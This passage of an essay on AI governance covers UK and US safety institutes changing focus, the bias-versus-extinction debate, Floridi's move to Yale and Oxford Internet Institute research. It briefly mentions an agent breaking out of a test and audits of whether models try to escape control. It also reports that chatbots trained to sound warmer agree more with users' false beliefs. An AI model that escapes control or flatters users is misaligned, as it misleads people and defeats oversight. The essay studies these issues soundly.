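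The timing and direction of the change suggest that talk of extinction did not cause it, although a body created to prevent catastrophes did end up ignoring discrimination, as the distraction argument would predict. If such talk had pushed bias out, the cut would probably have come in 2023, when the talk was loudest, and the institute would probably have spent the freed time on loss of control. Instead, the cut came 15 months after Bletchley, and ministers promised more work on crime and national security.

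In *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (2025), Meyer connects the change to Donald Trump's return to the White House. Days earlier, Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of the Paris summit, where Vice President JD Vance said he hadn't come to talk about AI safety. Meyer thought the institute also seemed to be giving up its concern about AI "running amok". Kyle's statement ten days later partly contradicts this, because he warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" and said the institute would be critical to dealing with them. In its *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025), the AI Now Institute, an American research group that concentrates on present harms, also describes a turn towards defence and national security.

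Events in the United States make this explanation more convincing. Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) reported that the Trump administration's mass firings were targeting the American AI Safety Institute. Biometric Update's *As Trump’s AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked* reported that government scientists' outside partners then had to delete "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives. If safety had been crowding out fairness, there would have been no reason to delete both. Brookings notes that Trump's AI plan also ordered officials to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's guide to managing AI risks.

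In June 2025 the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and was told to study "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity and chemical weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). A year later, an associated consortium also dropped "safety" from its name and shifted its focus to innovation and adoption, The National (2026) reported.

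National-security politics and the pursuit of growth are therefore the more likely causes in both countries, though this is an inference from timing and public statements, since neither government has published its internal discussions. Extinction talk may still have contributed indirectly. It encouraged politicians to rank dangers by how many people they could kill, and a hiring program that rejects women will always rank low by that measure. Kyle's department justified dropping bias by saying that the institute should study "the most serious risks".

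### After the labs asked for a slowdown

The heads of several leading AI companies called for a coordinated slowdown in September 2026. Lennard found the timing suspicious, because the calls came just as Americans across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and schools were banning AI from classrooms. She thinks talk of extinction lets executives avoid answering for such harms.

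Her examples also weaken her argument, because opposition to data centres and classroom AI grew during three years of repeated extinction warnings from executives and scientists. The warnings can't have done much to suppress that opposition, though they might still weaken it if legislators spend next year negotiating a slowdown and neglect water and electricity use.

The digital rights group Fight for the Future, which campaigns against AI surveillance and AI weapons, responded differently on the same day. Its *Don’t trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) opposes letting the executives write AI policy but accepts that their technology is dangerous. The group wants strict regulation that holds companies accountable for harm they have already done and prevents future harm. Wachter and Mittelstadt made a similar argument in October, citing the companies' own warnings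 as a reason to demand more from them.

These are statements by a few critics, and no study has yet compared coverage, grants or bills before and after the September calls. Three months is also too short for most budgets or laws to change. Researchers could do better than in 2023 by choosing their measures now. For example, they could record how many officials at each regulator work on discrimination, then ask next year where any who left have gone.

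### Policies that serve both aims

Some policies would help with both present harms and catastrophic risks. The British government's 2023 plan for its AI Safety Institute suggested a clear process for researchers and the public to report harms and vulnerabilities in AI systems. A rejected job applicant could use it to report a biased hiring program, and an engineer could use it to report an agent that had broken out of a test. In both cases, the process would need a form that people can find, staff to investigate, and a duty on the company to answer. Handling thousands of ordinary complaints would also make a regulator better prepared for a report of a dangerous system.

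Independent audits are another example, since the people who inspect a developer's records for bias can also check how it protects its most dangerous models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants outside evaluators to have offices, badges and laptops inside AI companies (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*). Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to this. Such evaluators could study discrimination as easily as loss of control, but only if their agreements let them. METR's agreement with OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack excluded one important question, so a law that defines what evaluators may see would be safer than relying on a company's invitation.

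Testing a model for bias and for loss of control in one audit takes less time than running two separate audits. Suppose it takes 40 days to get access to a developer, read its documents and interview its staff, then 30 days to test a model for bias and 30 to test whether it tries to escape control. Two separate audits would take 140 days, and a joint one would take 100. But once the shared work is done, each extra day spent on one set of tests leaves one less day for the other.

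The aims also compete elsewhere. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing bias and abuse from training data, which could make a hiring program fairer but might do nothing to stop a powerful system from pursuing a bad goal. Newsom objected that the catastrophic-risk bill covered only the largest models, when smaller, specialised ones could be just as harmful. Such a law would indeed miss most hiring programs, but regulating hiring programs instead would not cover a research model that never leaves its developer's computers.

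The conflict over open-source models may be the hardest to settle. Fight for the Future wants rules that don't undermine these models, which anyone can download and study. Outside researchers can more easily check them for discrimination without a company's permission, but nobody can take a model back after discovering that it helps people make weapons.

A government can't remove these conflicts, but it can keep the more frightening problem from automatically taking priority. It could give work on discrimination its own budget and staff, which ministers couldn't divert to a summit. The advisers who worried about algorithmic transparency in September 2023 had no such protection.

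## What changed when Floridi left for Yale in 2023?

Luciano Floridi, the OII's best-known philosopher, left for Yale in 2023, but most of the people who had worked with him stayed, including Wachter, Mittelstadt, Russell and Taddeo. Younger colleagues have since taken up the testing of language models, which AI safety researchers also care about.

### A new job

By 10 January 2023 Floridi had accepted an offer from Yale to become founding director of its Digital Ethics Center and a professor in its Cognitive Science Program. According to *Floridi to Lead New Digital Ethics Center at Yale* (2023), a repost of the announcement on mjd.id.au, he accepted because he wanted researchers from different departments to work together on the governance, ethical, legal and social implications of digital technologies. The center would be a separate academic unit within Yale's Faculty of Arts and Sciences,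 and he planned to hire a manager and several junior researchers. He kept his chair at the University of Bologna.

Floridi's Oxford professorship ended in July 2023, and he started at Yale that autumn. The faculty's dean, Tamar Gendler, said the new Digital Ethics Center would help Yale study "how digital technology will shape the future of humanity", according to Yale Daily News' *Yale establishes new Digital Ethics Center under Italian philosopher*. Floridi told the paper that the digital revolution was as important as the agricultural and industrial ones. He compared himself to a town dentist who tells people to floss before it's too late, and said the treatment can be painful, as when a company has to abandon its whole business strategy.

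Neither Floridi nor Yale mentioned the extinction debate as a reason for his move. He had accepted the job about two months before the open letter of March 2023 and more than four months before the 22-word statement on extinction, so a connection is unlikely. He had also been making fun of superintelligence since 2015 while working at Oxford, so he didn't need to leave to express that view.

### What became of the Digital Ethics Lab?

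Exeter College's *Professor Luciano Floridi to lead Digital Ethics Center at Yale University* (2023) still described Floridi as director of the Digital Ethics Lab in June 2023. The Oxford Internet Institute lists him as director only until June 2021, so he had probably stopped running the lab two years before he left. It is less clear when the lab itself ended, or whether anybody formally closed it. Taddeo's research group now studies some of the same topics, including cyber conflict and the civic duties of online platforms.

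At least one of Floridi's students followed him. Jess Morley, who studies the use of data and AI in healthcare, belonged to the lab and wrote her doctorate under him. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Jess Morley* page gives December 2023 as the end of her time there, and BMJ Future Health's *Jessica Morley* profile lists her as a postdoctoral researcher at the Yale center. Emmie Hine, a research associate at the center, also has an Oxford degree, but she studied for her doctorate at Bologna and KU Leuven, according to the Center for AI Policy's *Emmie Hine* profile.

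The two groups kept working together. Floridi and Taddeo edited *A Companion to Digital Ethics*, which came out in 2025, about two years after his move put them on different continents.

### The Yale center's work

The Yale Daily News reports that the new center aims to increase the benefits of digital innovation and reduce its risks. Floridi's lab had the same aim when the Oxford Internet Institute launched it in 2017. In its first months, the Yale center had a research team of five, three international fellows and two undergraduate assistants. They were studying the ethics and law of chips that connect to the brain, and how far countries can control their own digital infrastructure.

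The center also teaches. Yale Daily News' *New workshop series on digital ethics sparks multidisciplinary interest* (2024) reports on ten weekly workshops that Floridi led, with support from a Yale programme on AI and national power. In *several postdocs available at Yale's Digital Ethics Center*, Floridi invited postdoc applications by 1 March 2026.

One of the center's governance proposals concerns open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse. Some programmers publish their code under a "copyleft" licence, which requires anyone who adapts and distributes it to share the new version on the same terms. But a company might train an AI model on that code and keep the model private. In July 2025 Grant Shanklin, Hine, Floridi and others proposed a Contextual Copyleft AI licence, which would extend the copyleft requirement to models trained on the code, according to posts by the Yale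 Digital Ethics Center (2025).

A licence of this kind depends on copyright. If a court decides that developers may train on the code without permission, they can ignore the licence's terms. The project is still typical of Floridi because it starts from something companies already do and ends with a document that somebody could adopt.

Some of the center's research is closer to AI safety. Syed AbuMusab, a postdoctoral associate there, studies the alignment of AI with human values from a global perspective, according to MINT Lab's *Syed AbuMusab* profile. Safety researchers often ask how to make a powerful system reliably pursue any intended goal. A global perspective raises another problem, since people in different countries may want different things from the system.

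Floridi's main contribution on artificial general intelligence from Yale is the 2025 paper on agency, which developed his earlier thesis that AI acts without understanding. His interviews have been consistent with that thesis. In September 2026, the same month that the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown, he told the Argentine newspaper Perfil that people shouldn't try to slow AI down but should adopt it intelligently and critically. AI4People, which he chaired in 2018, had likewise counted using too little AI as a danger.

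It is harder to reconcile with the audits he helped to design. If an auditor tests a language model before release and finds a serious fault, the developer has to delay the release. Floridi could accept such delays and still oppose a general slowdown. But his confidence that a general slowdown is unnecessary depends on his forecast about superintelligence, and someone who gives that forecast only a 90% chance of being right might want both the audit delays and the slowdown.

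In Italpress' *Intelligenza artificiale, Floridi a New York* (2026), published in November, Floridi says that big technology companies have sold too many promises. They may have, but a company can exaggerate how much its products will help an office and still build a system that solves open problems in mathematics. Levi (2026), in *A teoria do apocalipse da IA é a soma de desinformação, propaganda*, introduces a later interview by saying that Floridi defends the "surprising" change AI represents but insists that nobody call it intelligence. So he now thinks more highly of AI's abilities but still doesn't consider it intelligent.

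### The colleagues who stayed

Wachter now divides her time between two countries. In June 2024 the Hasso Plattner Institute announced in *HPI looks forward to its second Humboldt Professorship* (2024) that she had won a Humboldt Professorship for Artificial Intelligence. The German government funds the €3.5 million award, which the institute describes as Germany's most highly endowed international research award. The Alexander von Humboldt Foundation's *Alexander von Humboldt Professorship for Artificial Intelligence 2025* page says she is to work on ethical and legal AI expertise and strengthen Potsdam's international competitiveness.

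She kept her Oxford professorship. The Weizenbaum Institute lists both professorships in her profile, and in June 2026 the Oxford Internet Institute was still reporting her press comments on its ethics page, this time about an American decision to cut off worldwide access to Anthropic's most powerful models.

Mittelstadt stayed as professor of data ethics and policy, and he too has a second post in Germany. According to the Weizenbaum Institute's *Prof. Brent Mittelstadt* page, he helps lead a research group in Berlin on how people set norms and make decisions. His publications since 2023 show that the programme depended little on Floridi. With Wachter, Russell and others he built OxonFair, a toolkit for making algorithms fairer, and he wrote a guide for European equality bodies on using the AI Act to investigate discrimination. With Will Hawkins and Russell he studied the spread of programs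 that make sexual deepfakes of people without their consent.

The same three researchers also studied whether fine-tuning changes how toxic a language model's answers are. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little more, usually on a small set of examples. A shop might fine-tune a chatbot to better answer questions about deliveries. If the extra training also weakened the model's tendency to avoid abusive language, the shop could unknowingly release a more toxic chatbot. Fine-tuning might similarly weaken a model's refusal to help with a weapon, so the question also matters for catastrophic risks.

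Taddeo has moved furthest from the old lab's subjects and now works on defence. Oxford made her a professor in September 2023, two months after Floridi's post ended, and she published *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* in 2024 (Oxford Internet Institute). Her group studies autonomous weapons, surveillance, cyber conflict and technologies that act on the brain (Oxford Internet Institute). She still teaches a course in digital ethics.

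People who worried about Google's funding in Floridi's time could ask similar questions about this work. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, a British government body, funded a project by Taddeo and three colleagues from June 2025 to February 2026. The Oxford Internet Institute's funding note refers to a document supplied "in confidence". Secrecy is normal in defence research, and an ethicist who refused it might never learn what the armed forces are planning. But it prevents outsiders from reading everything Taddeo tells the government and judging how critical it is.

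Work on defence also brings the OII closer to harms that can't be undone, such as a strike on the wrong building, whereas a company can reconsider a rejected job application. Taddeo doesn't need a theory of superintelligence to ask who should be able to stop an autonomous weapon, but her answer would be useful to someone who has such a theory.

### Testing the tests

The OII's most direct contribution to AI safety since 2023 is probably *Measuring what matters* (Bean, Hafner and colleagues, 2025), which reviewed 445 benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare AI models. Andrew Bean was a doctoral student at the OII, and the senior authors, Adam Mahdi and Luc Rocher, were associate professors there. The team of more than 40 included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Stanford and Yale, according to the OII's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are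 evaluated* (2025).

The review is about construct validity, which means whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. About half of the benchmarks were designed to measure something abstract, such as reasoning or harmlessness, without a clear definition of it. Suppose one test of harmlessness counts rude jokes and another counts instructions for making poison. A model could score 95% on the first and fail the second badly, so a regulator would learn almost nothing from a headline calling it "95% harmless".

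Some tests measure two things at once. If a model solves a logic puzzle but puts the answer in the wrong format, the test may mark it as bad at logic. Other tests reward memory, so a model may answer a primary-school maths question correctly and then fail when the numbers change.

Only 16% of the studies used statistical methods to compare models. This matters because luck can produce a gap between scores. If one model gets 84 of 100 randomly chosen questions right and another gets 80, a gap at least that large would occur about half the time even if the models were equally good. Safety tests have a similar problem with rare failures. A model that does something dangerous in 1% of attempts has a 37% chance of getting through 100 tests without a failure, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37.

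Bean and colleagues made eight recommendations, such as defining the skill, using realistic questions and reporting uncertainty, and turned them into a checklist. In *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, Bean reports that one reviewer said these are in some sense "well-known practices for writing a valid scientific paper". The reviewer is right, which makes the 16% more embarrassing.

Floridi's supporters might use the review to argue that claims of rapid progress rest on bad tests. It partly supports that argument, because a rising score may mean only that a model has memorised more. But it doesn't cast doubt on the mathematical results of 2026. Those are proofs rather than benchmark scores, and anyone with the right training or software can check them. The review casts at least as much doubt on companies' claims that their models are safe, since those claims usually depend on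 tests.

In April 2026 the Oxford Internet Institute reported that training chatbots to sound warmer made them up to 30% less accurate and 40% more likely to agree with users' false beliefs. This is an immediate danger to someone who asks a chatbot whether to stop taking a medicine. It also illustrates safety researchers' fear that developers will train a model for one quality and unintentionally change another.

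### Has the OII moved closer to AI safety?

The Oxford Internet Institute's digital ethics work has moved closer to AI safety research in its methods and some of its contacts. The benchmark review had a co-author from the UK AI Security Institute, whose work includes the risk of losing control of AI. Its funding notes list a grant from the AI Security Institute to one author and help from the London Initiative for Safe AI for another. Mittelstadt, Hawkins and Russell presented their fine-tuning paper at a workshop on safe generative AI. This would have seemed unlikely in November 2023, when Mittelstadt criticised the Bletchley summit, where Britain launched the AI Security Institute.

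These are still only a few papers from a department that also studies gig work and children's safety online. In a team of 40 people from many universities, one author's grant is weak evidence of what the others believe. A researcher can also work on better safety tests while thinking extinction very unlikely.

The OII's ethicists and lawyers have also continued to raise their old concern about accountability, now about newer technology. In April 2026 the Oxford Internet Institute listed a Lawfare article about Anthropic among its press coverage. Anthropic has written a "constitution" to describe how its Claude models should behave. Many safety researchers would ask whether training on such a document works, but the article warned that talk of constitutions and virtue could obscure who has the power to shape an AI system's behaviour and who has to answer for it.

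### Two closures on the other side

The researchers who took the risk of extinction most seriously lost more at Oxford than the digital ethicists did. The Future of Humanity Institute closed nine months after Floridi left, and the Global Priorities Institute closed in 2025.

| Date | Event at Oxford | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Floridi leaves the OII | A new center to direct at Yale |
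| April 2024 | Future of Humanity Institute closes | The philosophy faculty wouldn't renew its staff's contracts |
| December 2024 | The OII's Governance of Emerging Technologies programme ends | A fixed-term programme, already extended by two years |
| July 2025 | Global Priorities Institute closes | None in its closing statement |

The Global Priorities Institute opened in 2018 and brought together philosophers, economists and psychologists to ask how people can do the most good. It published Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill's best-known defence of strong longtermism, but it did not only promote that view. It also published several of David Thorstad's papers attacking arguments about existential risk, including one that questions the idea of an intelligence explosion. Another of its papers, by Adam Bales, describes how familiar harms from AI might add up to a catastrophe. Carl Shulman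 and Elliott Thornley discuss how much governments should pay to prevent catastrophes in a paper whose subtitle describes longtermism's role as "limited".

The closures therefore should not be taken as Oxford's judgment on extinction risk. The Future of Humanity Institute blamed "administrative headwinds". That is only its side of the story, but the freeze on its hiring began in 2020, well before the public quarrel about AI. A wish to silence one camp would not easily explain why the Global Priorities Institute survived 15 months longer, or why Oxford engineers went on warning politicians about dangerous AI.

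Work on these ideas also relied less on Oxford than before. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's closing statement, AI labs, government agencies and charities now work on topics that once depended on a small part of one philosophy department. Some of the institute's former staff planned to continue at Oxford, and the Global Priorities Institute left its research agendas online for others to take up.
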